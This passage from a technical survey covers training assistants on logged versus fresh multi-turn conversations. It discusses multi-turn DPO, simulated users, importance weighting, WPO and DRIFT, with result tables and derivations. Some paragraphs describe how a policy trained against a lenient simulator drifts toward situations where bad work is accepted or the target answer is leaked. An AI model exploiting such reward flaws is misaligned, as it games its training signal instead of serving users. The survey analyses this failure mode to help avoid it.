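For the 8-billion-parameter model, the logs were on-policy when training began, since the same model had written them. For the larger model, both the history and the responses were off-policy, and a weaker model had written them. Multi-turn DPO still raised the larger model's score by 6.8 points, while imitating the successful conversations lowered it by 3.1. This matches the single-turn results in which models trained with DPO learned from pairs written by weaker models. The smaller model gained 12.0 points from multi-turn DPO, but it also started lower, so the difference in gains does not measure the effect of off-policy data.

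Zhou and colleagues did not train any model in live conversations, because they wanted a method for cases where human collaborators are too expensive. Their results therefore show how much a model can gain from logged histories, but not how much more it would have gained from fresh ones.

### Online training after offline training

*COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) includes an online stage in training an assistant to find out what the user wants before answering. When asked for a function that splits a text file into words, for instance, Llama 3.1 8B without this training also converted the text to lower case and dropped common words. It didn't check whether the user wanted this, whereas the trained model asked first.

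To reward such questions, the method scores each candidate reply by how the conversation continues after it. A simulated user and the assistant continue from the reply three times, for up to two more turns each time. The reply's score is the average of the three results, each of which combines task success, the length of the conversation, and a judge's rating of how engaged the assistant was.

For offline DPO, GPT-4o wrote the assistant's side of the conversations, so both the histories and the responses were off-policy. For online DPO, training continued from the offline model, which wrote the assistant's side itself. The task scores in the table measure similarity to a target article, the pass rate of the code, and accuracy in maths. All figures are on a scale of 0 to 100.

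| Task | Score: untrained | Offline DPO | Online DPO | Interactivity: untrained | Offline DPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 32.2 | 36.4 | 36.8 | 46.0 | 82.0 | 92.0 |
| Code | 9.3 | 12.3 | 13.0 | 22.0 | 46.7 | 52.0 |
| Maths | 11.0 | 15.5 | 16.5 | 44.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 |

Most of the improvement in task scores came from the off-policy stage. Online training then added at most one point, which in maths is two of the 200 problems. It raised interactivity by five to ten points, but a judge's rating of engagement was also part of the training reward.

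Even these gains are hard to attribute to on-policy data, because the online model had more training than the offline one. A fair control would train the offline model for another pass on GPT-4o's conversations. The online stage also changed the histories and the responses at the same time.

Wu and colleagues also tested PPO, a standard RL algorithm, starting from a model that had only imitated GPT-4o's conversations. Online training with PPO raised the document score from 35.2 to 38.5 and the code score from 11.7 to 14.0, but lowered the maths score from 13.5 to 13.0. The document and code gains were larger than those from online DPO, perhaps because the imitation model had more left to learn.

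In a study of 201 people writing documents, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4% compared with the untrained model. No participants used the offline version, so the study cannot show whether online training made a difference to them.

### Changing only the history

The REFUEL experiments did not include a fresh history with a response from elsewhere. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) describes a method that uses this combination, but without preference pairs. Laban and colleagues had found that models do much worse when a task arrives in pieces, and Chen, Wu and Leskovec wanted to fix this. Their method relies on the same model usually succeeding when it gets all the pieces in one message.

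Training begins with SFT on conversations in which the assistant asks for missing information instead of guessing. The original model then receives the complete task in one message and writes an answer. The model being trained receives the same task in pieces over several turns and writes every reply before the last. At the final turn, training adjusts the probability it gives each token of the answer to match the original model's. The history therefore comes from the current policy, and the answer comes from an older version of it that saw the complete task at once.

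Chen and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school maths problems, changing only the source of the earlier assistant replies. In conversations that revealed the problem piece by piece, the model's accuracy rose from 44.7% to 55.6% with SFT. Adding the second stage raised it to 60.0% when the earlier replies came from a fixed collection, and to 71.7% when they came from the model itself. The 71.7% is about the same as the original model's accuracy when it saw the whole problem at once.

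A gain of 11.7 points from the history alone is much larger than the 2.0 to 3.7 points that fresh histories added to the five-turn averages in the REFUEL experiments. The task was chosen to make history matter, since every problem arrived in pieces and an early guess could spoil the final answer. The fixed replies were appropriate requests for more information, so a model trained on them got no practice giving the right answer after a bad start. Chen and colleagues tested one model on only about 100 problems, though they ran each problem ten times, and their result is the clearest evidence in this group that the source of the earlier replies can matter by itself.

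With the full method, five models from four families reached 92% to 100% of their original single-message accuracy. However, the method lowered the accuracy of the smallest, Llama 3.2 3B, from 60.2% to 52.6% when it received the pieces as a list in one message. The simulated user was cooperative and never revised what it had said, except in a small extra test where it gave some false values and corrected them later. In that test, the trained Llama 3.1 8B was about as accurate as before.

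*MAIGO* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea but also trains the earlier replies. The model generates its own replies in the piecemeal conversation, and a slowly updated copy of the model supplies the target probabilities for them. For replies before the last, the copy receives the user's messages but none of the assistant's. For the final answer, it also receives the complete task. This trains the model to reply as it would if its earlier mistakes were not in the conversation.

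Before training the model, Zheng and colleagues tested how much those earlier replies mattered. They took finished conversations, deleted all the assistant's earlier replies and had the model answer again. Accuracy rose from 60.2% to 78.0% in maths and from 16.8% to 54.5% on tasks that required software tools, but by only about five points in database queries and coding. In their version of this test, Li and colleagues also found a large gain on tool calls but a loss on coding, so how much a model's own history hurts its accuracy depends on the task.

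MAIGO raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in piecemeal conversations from 52.8% to 66.1%, while the model's accuracy on complete tasks changed by no more than a point. SFT reached 53.0%, and GRPO, a form of RL that rewarded only correct answers, reached 55.2% with the same number of training steps. GRPO also learns from the model's own samples, so on-policy data alone were not enough to match MAIGO's gain. MAIGO's token-by-token targets gave the model much more information about each reply than GRPO's single reward at the end.

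When Zheng and colleagues removed training on the earlier replies, the average fell to 61.6%. About two-thirds of MAIGO's improvement therefore came from the model learning to answer well at the end of its own conversations, and the rest from learning to write better replies earlier in them.

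## Simulated users and the cost of on-policy conversations

A model can learn from its own conversations only if a user replies to it, and in nearly all the experiments with fresh histories, another language model played the user. Simulation removes the mismatch in logged conversations, where real people respond to an assistant other than the one in training, but introduces another because the user is no longer real. The gym customer in the log wanted a shorter letter because an older model had written a full page. A simulated customer would respond to the current model's own letter, but might accept one that a real customer would have rejected.

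### What a simulated user is told

The usual simulator is an ordinary assistant model prompted to act as a user. Wang and colleagues, who derived the bound on drifting histories, print their full prompt. It contains a description of the task, the complete request or a reference answer, and the conversation so far. It tells the simulator to stay in character, make occasional mistakes, and be vague at first so that the assistant has to ask for details. Before each message, the simulator summarises the assistant's current answer and writes out its own reasoning. It ends the conversation with a fixed signal once its request has been met or it judges that the assistant can't help.

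The information a simulator has depends on the task. In *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a simulated maths student has the whole problem but reveals it in parts. A simulated writer has only a summary of the finished document, and a simulated patient has a medical profile. A simulator that has the answer can detect the assistant's errors, but it can also reveal the answer to the assistant.

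### Training a model to write user messages

Assistant models have learned to be helpful and thorough, which most users are not. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, therefore trained Llama 3 8B on the users' side of about 344,000 WildChat conversations. With $I$ for a short statement of what the user wants, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \log P_\phi(x_{t+1} \mid I, s_t, y_t)\right]$$

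The simulator learns to write the first message from the statement of intent $I$ alone, and to produce an end marker after the last assistant reply. GPT-4o wrote these statements and kept them general, because the simulator only repeats a detailed one. Without any statement, a developer can't direct the simulator to a particular task.

Models prompted to play the user often slipped back into the assistant's role. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it was unsure and asked for the answer. GPT-4o avoided answering its own question in only 39% of cases, compared with 94% for the trained model. GPT-4o also rarely ended a conversation where the real user had.

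In maths and coding conversations with GPT-4o as the assistant, the average score was 74.6 when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4 when the trained simulator did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic. But the trained simulator revealed only about 76% of the information needed for the task, against 85% for GPT-4o, and it often added requirements that weren't in the task, so some of the drop may come from flaws in the simulator. No people tried the same tasks, so the experiment can't show which score is closer to what GPT-4o would get with real users.

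### What 10,000 pairs cost

The table extends the earlier count of new messages to 10,000 pairs from five-turn conversations. "Steps in sequence" is the number of messages in one conversation that must be generated one after another.

| Design | Assistant messages | User messages | Steps in sequence | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All logged | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logged history, fresh responses | 20,000 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
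| Fresh history, last turn only | 60,000 | 40,000 | 9 | 7.2 |
| Fresh history, any turn | 80,000 | 60,000 | 9 | 10.5 |

The last column is based on 300-token replies, 50-token user messages, an assistant with 8 billion parameters and a simulator with 70 billion, the model sizes Gao and colleagues used for REFUEL. Each token a model reads or writes counts once, weighted by that model's size. Judging and training are excluded.

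On these assumptions, the assistant processes 20.5 million tokens in both last-turn designs, because it must read any history it didn't write. Most of the extra computation comes from the large simulator, which must read each long reply before writing a short message. With a simulator of 8 billion parameters, the last two figures would fall to 1.7 and 2.4. These figures would still understate the difference in waiting time, since models write much more slowly than they read.

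Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* that a limit of five rounds covers 91% of WildChat conversations.

Reinforcement learning can require far more conversations than this. Wang and colleagues sampled 32 conversations of up to seven rounds for each prompt. Their settings imply 8,192 conversations per training step, so ten steps of maths training could generate over a million messages. Each task took four to eight hours on 32 GPUs.

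Judging the assistant's replies takes additional computation. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulators that rate the assistant's last reply before writing the next message. Using these ratings as the reward worked about as well as using separate judge models and cut the computation for a training run by more than half.

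Human users are much slower than simulated ones. In Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues' *Lost in Simulation* (2026), participants were expected to take 35 to 40 minutes to complete four customer-service conversations. At that rate, 10,000 conversations would take about 1,500 hours.

### The simulator bound

Wang and colleagues limit the harm from an unrealistic user in much the same way as they limited the harm from off-policy histories. This time the policy $\pi$ stays fixed and talks to both real users, who respond according to $T$, and simulated users, who respond according to $\hat{T}$. The simulator error at turn $t$ is

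$$\delta_t = \mathbb{E}_{(s,y)}\,\lVert T(\cdot \mid s,y) - \hat{T}(\cdot \mid s,y) \rVert_1$$

averaged over the histories and replies that occur with real users. Let $\Delta_t$ be the distance between the real and simulated histories. The proof assumes that both kinds of conversation have the same opening messages, so $\Delta_0 = 0$. (In the experiments, the simulator wrote the opening message too.) The policy treats identical histories alike, so its replies can't increase the distance. Each user message adds at most $\delta_t$, which gives $\Delta_{t+1} \le \Delta_t + \delta_t$. Adding up the turns as before leads to

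$$|J_{\text{real}}(\pi) - J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)| \;\le\; R_{\max} \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} (H-i)\,\delta_i$$

This bound has the same form as the policy bound, with the simulator's error in place of the policy's deviation. An error of 0.1 at every turn again gives a bound of 1.5 for five turns. If the reward depends only on the history and the assistant's reply, the user's response to the final reply can't affect it, so the factor becomes $H-i-1$ and the bound falls to 1.0.

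The simulator bound is more directly useful than the policy bound, because it compares the score that training tries to raise with the score that matters. Let $\hat{\pi}$ be the best policy with simulated users and $\pi^*$ the best with real ones, and write $B(\pi)$ for the right-hand side of the bound. Since $\hat{\pi}$ scores at least as well as $\pi^*$ in simulation,

$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi^*) - J_{\text{real}}(\hat{\pi}) \;\le\; B(\pi^*) + B(\hat{\pi})$$

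Training in simulation therefore loses little if the simulator is accurate for both policies. But $B(\hat{\pi})$ depends on the conversations the trained policy produces. If the simulator accepts bad work in some situations, training will push the policy towards those situations, and the error can be much larger after training than before. Like the policy bound, this bound is too loose in practice to give a useful number.

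### When a simulator is worse than a log

Wang and colleagues tested their method, Calibrated Interactive RL, on Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. They trained the model with reinforcement learning on whole conversations instead of preference pairs. In maths tutoring, the reward depended on whether the final answer was correct. In document editing, the reward was BLEU, a measure of how many words and phrases the final document shares with a target version.

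One simulator was Qwen2.5-7B with a prompt, and the other was the same model after SFT on simulated users' messages. The table compares the earlier results for fixed histories and the prompted simulator with those for the untrained model, the trained simulator, and offline DPO with the CollabLLM method. All figures are averages over three runs on 200 test cases, with the standard deviation between runs.

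| Training | Maths accuracy (%) | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 ± 0.6 | 32.2 ± 1.5 |
| Offline DPO | 82.3 ± 1.9 | 33.1 ± 0.4 |
| RL on fixed histories | 85.0 ± 0.0 | 33.8 ± 1.8 |
| RL with the prompted simulator | 89.3 ± 3.4 | 26.1 ± 1.2 |
| RL with the trained simulator | 91.5 ± 1.3 | 34.6 ± 1.0 |

The clearest result is in editing, where training with the prompted simulator left the model well below its starting point. Using the trained simulator instead recovered 8.5 points. The simulator's other effects are less certain. In maths, the trained simulator's 2.2-point lead over the prompted one could be due to chance. In editing, its lead over fixed histories was only 0.8 points, less than the variation between runs.

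Wang and colleagues report that prompted simulators tended to accept wrong answers or reveal the correct one too early. The editing reward was computed by comparing the final document with the target, not by the simulator. But if the simulator revealed parts of the target, the model could earn a high reward without learning to find out what the user wanted, and it would then fail with a more careful user at test time. The model's output also grew from about 2,500 to 4,000 tokens per conversation, which could lower BLEU.

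The experiment doesn't test whether the trained simulator resembled people. Its training data came from conversations in which Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, played the user with the untrained Gemma model, although Wang and colleagues describe the data as human interactions. Qwen3-235B also played the user in the final test and judged the maths answers. The trained simulator may have helped because it prepared Gemma for that particular test user.

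The fixed histories appear to come from the same kind of conversation. If so, the Gemma model wrote the assistant's replies before training, and the histories were on-policy when training began. The comparison then shows the effect of keeping the histories fixed while the model changes, which is likely to be smaller than the effect of using another assistant's logs.

### How simulated users differ from people

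*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 airline and retail tasks. Each person or simulator played a customer and talked to the same assistant. The paper compared how they wrote, shared information, asked for clarification, reacted to errors and rated the assistant, as well as how often the assistant succeeded.

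The score for each behaviour is $100 \times 2\min(M,H)/(M+H)$, where $M$ is the simulator's rate and $H$ is the human rate. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of about 48. The best simulator averaged 76.0 across all six measures, while separate groups of people averaged 92.7 when compared with each other.

Simulated customers wrote longer messages than human customers, gave more details at once, and complained less when something went wrong. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's. These differences usually make the assistant's task easier. The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators.

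In this comparison, Qwen3-235B, the source of Wang and colleagues' training data, scored 71.1, and Qwen2.5-7B, their prompted simulator, scored 69.5. The prompts and tasks were different, but the scores give little reason to think imitating the larger model would make the smaller one much more humanlike.

Results also depend on which model simulates the user. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the assistant on a set of retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer, and the assistant's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then asked people to play the customer in 18 of the tasks, chosen to cover all levels of difficulty. On tasks that the assistant had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with US participants. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of five simulated runs, its success rate with people was only 39.0%.

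Part of this disagreement is probably due to chance. Five runs give only a rough estimate of a task's difficulty, so success rates on the tasks that looked hardest should rise in any second test, even with the same simulator. This effect can't easily explain the differences between groups of people, since every group was compared with the same simulated results. The average gap between simulated and human success rates was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A policy trained with such a simulator could serve some people worse than its scores suggest.

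More capable models are not reliably better at simulating users. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) had models answer a question and then write the user's next message, without any instructions for playing a user. Within the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy on school maths rose from about 41% for the smallest model to 96.8% for the largest, but the rate of genuine follow-up messages stayed near 0% when the models chose the most likely token at every step. More random sampling raised the rate to 22% for one mid-sized model, which suggests that the models have some of the ability but rarely use it by default.

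A more detailed prompt can also fail. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration, it became less polite, as intended, but also more hesitant than people are, and its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. However, *SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes that simulators given detailed user profiles can be an effective, cheap substitute for people in evaluating assistants.

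Simulated conversations can score high for realism despite serious faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, introduced ten faults into simulated conversations, such as changing the user's goal or accepting broken work. Three existing sets of measures, including SimulatorArena's, each detected only five or six of them. Their combined scores were even higher for simulated users instructed to accept broken work, which is the fault most likely to mislead training. A new set of measures detected all ten, but the same team designed both the faults and those measures.

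### Whether a more realistic user trains a better assistant

Suh and colleagues provide the best direct evidence. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B with reinforcement learning, changing only the simulator and keeping the same judges and training method. All the simulators used Qwen2.5-14B. The first column below gives win rates over the untrained assistant on WildBench, and the second gives win rates in a study with 283 people.

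| Simulator | WildBench (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 55.4 | 50.6 |
| Prompted, with real opening messages | 59.9 | |
| Prompted, with personas | 61.3 | |
| Fine-tuned on WildChat users' messages | 68.4 | 58.1 |

The assistant trained with the basic prompted simulator earned higher rewards during training, but people liked it no better than the untrained one. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator did improve, and it also beat the one trained with the prompted simulator in 57.3% of the human comparisons. WildBench may favour the fine-tuned simulator because the benchmark's tasks also come from WildChat, but that doesn't explain people's preferences in the study.

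The benefit was largest in creative writing, role play and editing. In maths and coding, the two simulators gave similar results on WildBench. This is another reason to be cautious about Wang and colleagues' small maths gain from a trained simulator, although they used longer tutoring conversations.

A simulator may be realistic in the setting it learned from and poor elsewhere. In the customer-service comparison, UserLM-8B, the WildChat-trained simulator from *Flipping the Dialogue*, scored 62.0, below many prompted models, and sometimes introduced itself as a customer-service agent. WildChat users mostly bring their own requests to a chatbot, whereas the customer-service tasks require the simulator to follow a detailed script.

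Training a simulator on logs also brings back part of the off-policy problem. A simulator trained on WildChat-1M has learned how people reacted to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, but it must predict how they would react to the current policy. That becomes harder as training changes the policy's replies. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes a newer simulator, UserLM-2.0. Its developers trained and tested it with only one assistant model, and they recommend exposing simulators to both stronger and weaker assistants.

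Developers can also train a simulator on user behaviour that appears too rarely in ordinary logs. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that training on 13 kinds of user behaviour made a simulator more realistic. The simulator remained cooperative in nearly all the test conversations that did not call for difficult behaviour.

### What live users could supply

Conversations between real people and the current policy would avoid both mismatches, but they contain few explicit judgements. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro label 238,636 follow-up messages in WildChat. About 14% criticised the assistant's last reply, and just over 1% praised it. At that rate of criticism, a developer would need about 71,000 follow-up messages to collect 10,000 criticised replies. Each criticised reply would provide an on-policy history and rejected response, but a model would still have to write the chosen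 response. Showing users two replies at some turns, as Anthropic did with its crowdworkers, would provide a direct comparison even when users don't complain.

Live users can also say whether the conversation achieved what they wanted. In the customer-service study by Zhou and colleagues, an automatic check compared the final state of a database with the expected one. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and about a third of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. People aren't always right, since a customer may not notice that the assistant changed the wrong order. But a reward based only on the automatic check would often penalize conversations that left the user satisfied.

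Because human time is scarce, Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons and asking people to repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. They also advise using separate human conversations to improve a simulator and to test it, because a simulator tested on the people it learned from could look realistic simply by copying them.

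## Ways to make logged conversations more useful

Live users are scarce and simulated users don't react quite like real ones, so developers have good reason to get more out of the conversations they already have. They can mix data from different sources, sample new responses at logged turns, or have an expert take over midway. They can also weight logged conversations differently, draw a different training signal from them, or periodically replace the data.

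### Importance weights over turns

A pollster who interviewed too few young people can correct the result by counting each young person's answer more heavily. Importance weighting does the same with conversations. Suppose the gym customer's opening request drew three kinds of reply, and that an older model and the current one differ in how often they give each:

| First reply | Older model | Current model | Weight |
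|---|---|---|---|
| A full-page letter | 50% | 10% | 0.2 |
| A short letter | 45% | 50% | 1.1 |
| A question about the contract | 5% | 40% | 8 |

Each weight is the second percentage divided by the first. Of 1,000 conversations logged with the older model, the 50 that began with a question now count as 400, and the 500 that began with a full page count as 100. The weighted log has the mix of openings that the current model would have produced. If the older model had never asked about the contract, though, weighting could not make up for the missing conversations.

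For a whole conversation, the weight is its probability under the current policy $\pi$ divided by its probability under the policy $\pi'$ that wrote the log:

$$w = \frac{\rho(x_1)\,\pi(y_1 \mid s_1)\,T(x_2 \mid s_1, y_1)\,\pi(y_2 \mid s_2)\cdots}{\rho(x_1)\,\pi'(y_1 \mid s_1)\,T(x_2 \mid s_1, y_1)\,\pi'(y_2 \mid s_2)\cdots} = \prod_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\pi(y_h \mid s_h)}{\pi'(y_h \mid s_h)}$$

The user's probabilities, $T$, are the same for both models and cancel, which leaves only the assistant's turns. The developer therefore needs no model of the user, and the user messages in the weighted data are real. (The cancellation fails if people's habits have changed since the log was made.)

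In a preference pair at turn $h$, the history's weight is the product of the ratios for the $h-1$ earlier replies. A logged candidate response adds its own ratio, while a response freshly sampled from the current policy needs no correction. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove the matching result for tokens in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*. They show that the product up to the current token is enough to remove the bias, and that the later ratios average to one and only add noise. If the judge scores the whole conversation, however, correcting the score also requires the later ratios, because the older model wrote the ending too.

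### How quickly the weights degenerate

Suppose the logarithm of each turn's ratio follows a normal distribution with variance 1, independently of the other turns. Weights average 1 over the log, which forces each logarithm to have a mean of $-1/2$. After $H$ turns, $\log w$ has mean $-H/2$ and variance $H$. If $z$ is normal with mean $m$ and variance $v$, the average of $e^z$ is $e^{m+v/2}$, so

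$$\mathbb{E}[w^2] = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{2\log w}\big] = e^{-H + 2H} = e^{H}$$

The effective sample size estimates how many conversations from the current policy would give an equally precise average. For $n$ weighted conversations, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{(\mathbb{E}[w])^2}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]} = n\,e^{-H}$$

If each turn reduces the effective sample size by a factor of $e$, 10,000 logged conversations are equivalent to about 3,700 after one turn, 500 after three, and 67 after five. After ten turns, the effective sample size is less than one, and most of the weight falls on a handful of conversations that the current model is relatively likely to produce.

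A variance of 1 per turn is optimistic. Zhang and colleagues point out that the variance of the log weight grows in proportion to the number of tokens if the tokens' ratios are independent. A 300-token reply therefore has a variance of 1 only if the two models' token probabilities typically differ by about 6%. If they differ by 20%, the variance is 12, and a single reply reduces the effective sample size to roughly 1/160,000 of its actual size.

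Developers usually cap the weights, which reduces the noise but brings back some bias. Zhang and colleagues widen the cap with the square root of the token's position, because a fixed cap rarely affects early tokens but constantly affects late ones. Their method had the best average scores when Qwen3 models solved maths problems with a Python tool over up to five turns. But it corrected only for data from a slightly older version of the same model, so the ratios started close to one.

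*Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (Li, Elmahdy and colleagues, 2025) keeps the weights moderate by averaging instead. For each turn, it takes the mean of the tokens' log ratios rather than the sum. If a 300-token reply is 20 times as likely under the current model, its log ratio is about 3, the mean is 0.01, and the weight is 1.01. A weight this close to 1 corrects very little, and it ignores the earlier turns, so the mismatch in histories remains. The benefit is more stable training. In an uncorrected run with a 7-billion-parameter search agent, the ratios on formatting tokens became erratic shortly before update 250. The agent then stopped producing valid tool calls, the gradients exploded and its success rate collapsed. The stabilised versions avoided such collapses.

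A more basic obstacle to using any of these weights on old logs is that the denominator needs the probability the original model gave each token, and public logs such as WildChat store only text. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, who make this point in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, tried to estimate the missing probabilities by fine-tuning a model on the logged replies, but in preliminary experiments this made no meaningful difference. Even with stored probabilities, the ratios can be biased. *RTPO* (2026) describes this happening when agents write their replies from a shortened or summarised history but training recalculates the probabilities from the full one. A company that hopes to reuse its conversations should therefore save each token's probability and the exact prompt the model received.

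### Weighting pairs by the current policy alone

Weighted preference optimization (WPO) does without the missing denominator. In *WPO*, Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) start from a thought experiment. If we sampled pairs of responses from the current policy forever and kept only those already labelled in the dataset, each pair would appear in proportion to $\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid s)\,\pi_\theta(y^- \mid s)$. Instead of sampling, WPO multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight of this form, which requires only the dataset and the current model.

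The raw product would be vanishingly small for long responses, so WPO uses an average over tokens:

$$w(y) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s, y_{<t})}{\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid s, y_{<t})^2}\right)$$

The denominator is the average probability of a token that the model samples at that position. It corrects for the model being more confident on some prompts than on others and brings the weights of the model's own samples close to 1. The pair's weight is $w(y^+)\,w(y^-)$. Training treats this weight as a constant, since otherwise the model could reduce its loss just by making the pairs unlikely.

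In the earlier example, four responses, A to D, have probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01. If each is a single token, the denominator is 0.458, and WPO gives "B over A" a weight of 0.86, "B over C" 0.13, "D over A" 0.03 and "D over C" 0.004. It thus removes most of the influence of pairs that give little information about the model's usual responses. But it also does this to "D over A", which may be the most valuable pair if D is a better answer than the model would generate by itself. In real text, averaging over tokens weakens this effect, because even an unfamiliar response consists mostly of predictable words.

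Zhou and colleagues trained two models on UltraFeedback and on a second dataset that combined each model's own responses with GPT-4 Turbo's. The table shows length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rates, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 26.0 |
| DPO, UltraFeedback pairs | 20.6 | 28.2 |
| WPO, UltraFeedback pairs | 24.4 | 33.8 |
| DPO, own and GPT-4 Turbo responses | 37.9 | 44.2 |
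| WPO, own and GPT-4 Turbo responses | 42.0 | 45.8 |

WPO added between 1.6 and 5.6 points, while changing the data added 16 or 17 to DPO. The second set had better responses as well as more on-policy ones, so being on-policy may not explain the whole gain from changing the data, but reweighting clearly couldn't replace new data. With the second set, Llama 3 also scored lower on school maths after WPO (66.7%) than after DPO (75.1%).

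Most of WPO's benefit came from weighting pairs by the rejected response. Doing only that worked about as well as full WPO, while weighting only by the chosen response usually did worse than plain DPO. Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect may explain this, since WPO gives a low weight to pairs whose rejected response is already unlikely.

WPO weights a preference pair using only its two candidate responses, so a pair can get a high weight even if the current policy would never have written the earlier replies in the conversation. Zhou and colleagues say they did not address multi-turn conversations. A developer could extend the weight to cover the earlier replies, but this would discard even more of the log.

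*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) restores the denominator of the importance ratio, using the reference model in place of the unknown writer. Each response's ratio starts at 1. If training halves the probability of both responses in a pair, the pair's weight drops to 0.25, which reduces its influence and automatically slows training. On summarisation with a weak penalty for drifting from the reference model, DPO's performance peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined, while the weighted version held steady or improved. On Anthropic's conversations, the weighted version's win rate against the dataset's chosen responses was 74.0%, compared with 71.1% for DPO. Other models wrote those responses, so the ratio corrects only for how far the policy has moved since training began, not for the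 initial difference between the writers and the reference model.

*Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in one failed run, the SFT model had notably low confidence at turns 10 and 11, where the agent went wrong. The method gives extra weight to such turns, while WPO's logic would give them less. A low probability can mean either that a response is irrelevant to the current policy or that the step needs attention.

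### DRIFT

A developer who generates the conversations with the starting model knows which policy produced them. *DRIFT* (Mu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this to avoid needing token probabilities. The model gets up to five attempts at a maths problem. An automatic checker responds to each wrong answer with the same message, "Incorrect. Please think again.", and the conversation ends at the first correct answer. The method collects 16 conversations for each problem before training.

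The algebra is the same as for DPO, applied to whole conversations. Let $\tau$ be a conversation, $R(\tau)$ its score and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the distribution of conversations under the starting model. The best distribution for the RL objective is

$$p^*(\tau) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w(\tau) = \frac{p^*(\tau)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)} = \frac{e^{R(\tau)/\beta}}{Z}$$

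Importance weights usually correct for the difference between an old policy and the current one. DRIFT's weights instead correct for the difference between the starting model and the ideal one. They depend only on the score, so they don't require a product over turns that could become very large. DRIFT estimates $Z$ as the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ over the 16 conversations, then runs SFT with each example's loss multiplied by its weight.

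A correct first attempt scores 1, a correct second attempt 0.9, a third 0.81 and so on, with a penalty for repeating an answer. The paper sets $\beta$ to 0.1. Suppose that out of 16 conversations, four succeed on the first attempt, four succeed on the second, and eight fail without repeating an answer. Each first-attempt success then gets a weight of about 2.9, each second-attempt success about 1.1, and each failure almost zero. But if all 16 fail, their weights still average 1, so the model learns to reproduce wrong answers.

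DRIFT trains only on the last reply, since the checker rejected all the earlier ones. The rejected attempts stay in the history, so the model practises recovering from its own mistakes, which an expert's logs don't contain. The table shows the average percentage of questions solved within five attempts on six benchmarks. UFO is an online RL method that generates new conversations throughout training.

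| Training | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 64.8 | 48.1 |
| SFT on the same conversations, unweighted | 54.9 | 65.6 | 50.0 |
| DRIFT | 60.5 | 68.3 | 55.6 |
| UFO | 60.2 | 67.9 | 56.1 |

DRIFT matched online training while using about as much compute as SFT. But some of the gain over SFT comes from guessing. The average includes GPQA questions, which have four options, so a model that never repeats an answer is certain to be right within five attempts, and both DRIFT and UFO penalise repetition. On the three maths benchmarks alone, weighting added 2.8 points for the smallest model and 5.0 for Llama.

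The method suits short conversations with an automatic checker, and Mu and colleagues leave open-ended dialogue to future work. Real users would complicate both the derivation and the scoring. A fixed rejection message doesn't affect the outcome, but users vary, so weighting conversations by their scores would favour those in which the user happened to be easy to please. If the logs came from another model, the same weights would train the model to resemble an improved version of that other model.

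The conversations also go out of date as training proceeds. Mu and colleagues raised the smallest model's average from 60.5% to 61.2% by regenerating them halfway through, with the total number of updates unchanged. Running 100 updates of DRIFT and then 100 of UFO worked better, scoring 2.3 points higher than 200 updates of UFO.

### Learning from the user's next message

Kleine Buening and colleagues use the message that followed a logged reply to work out which parts of the reply were wrong, whereas weights can only change how much the reply counts. Their method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), is unrelated to Kong and colleagues' segment-level method, which is also abbreviated SDPO.

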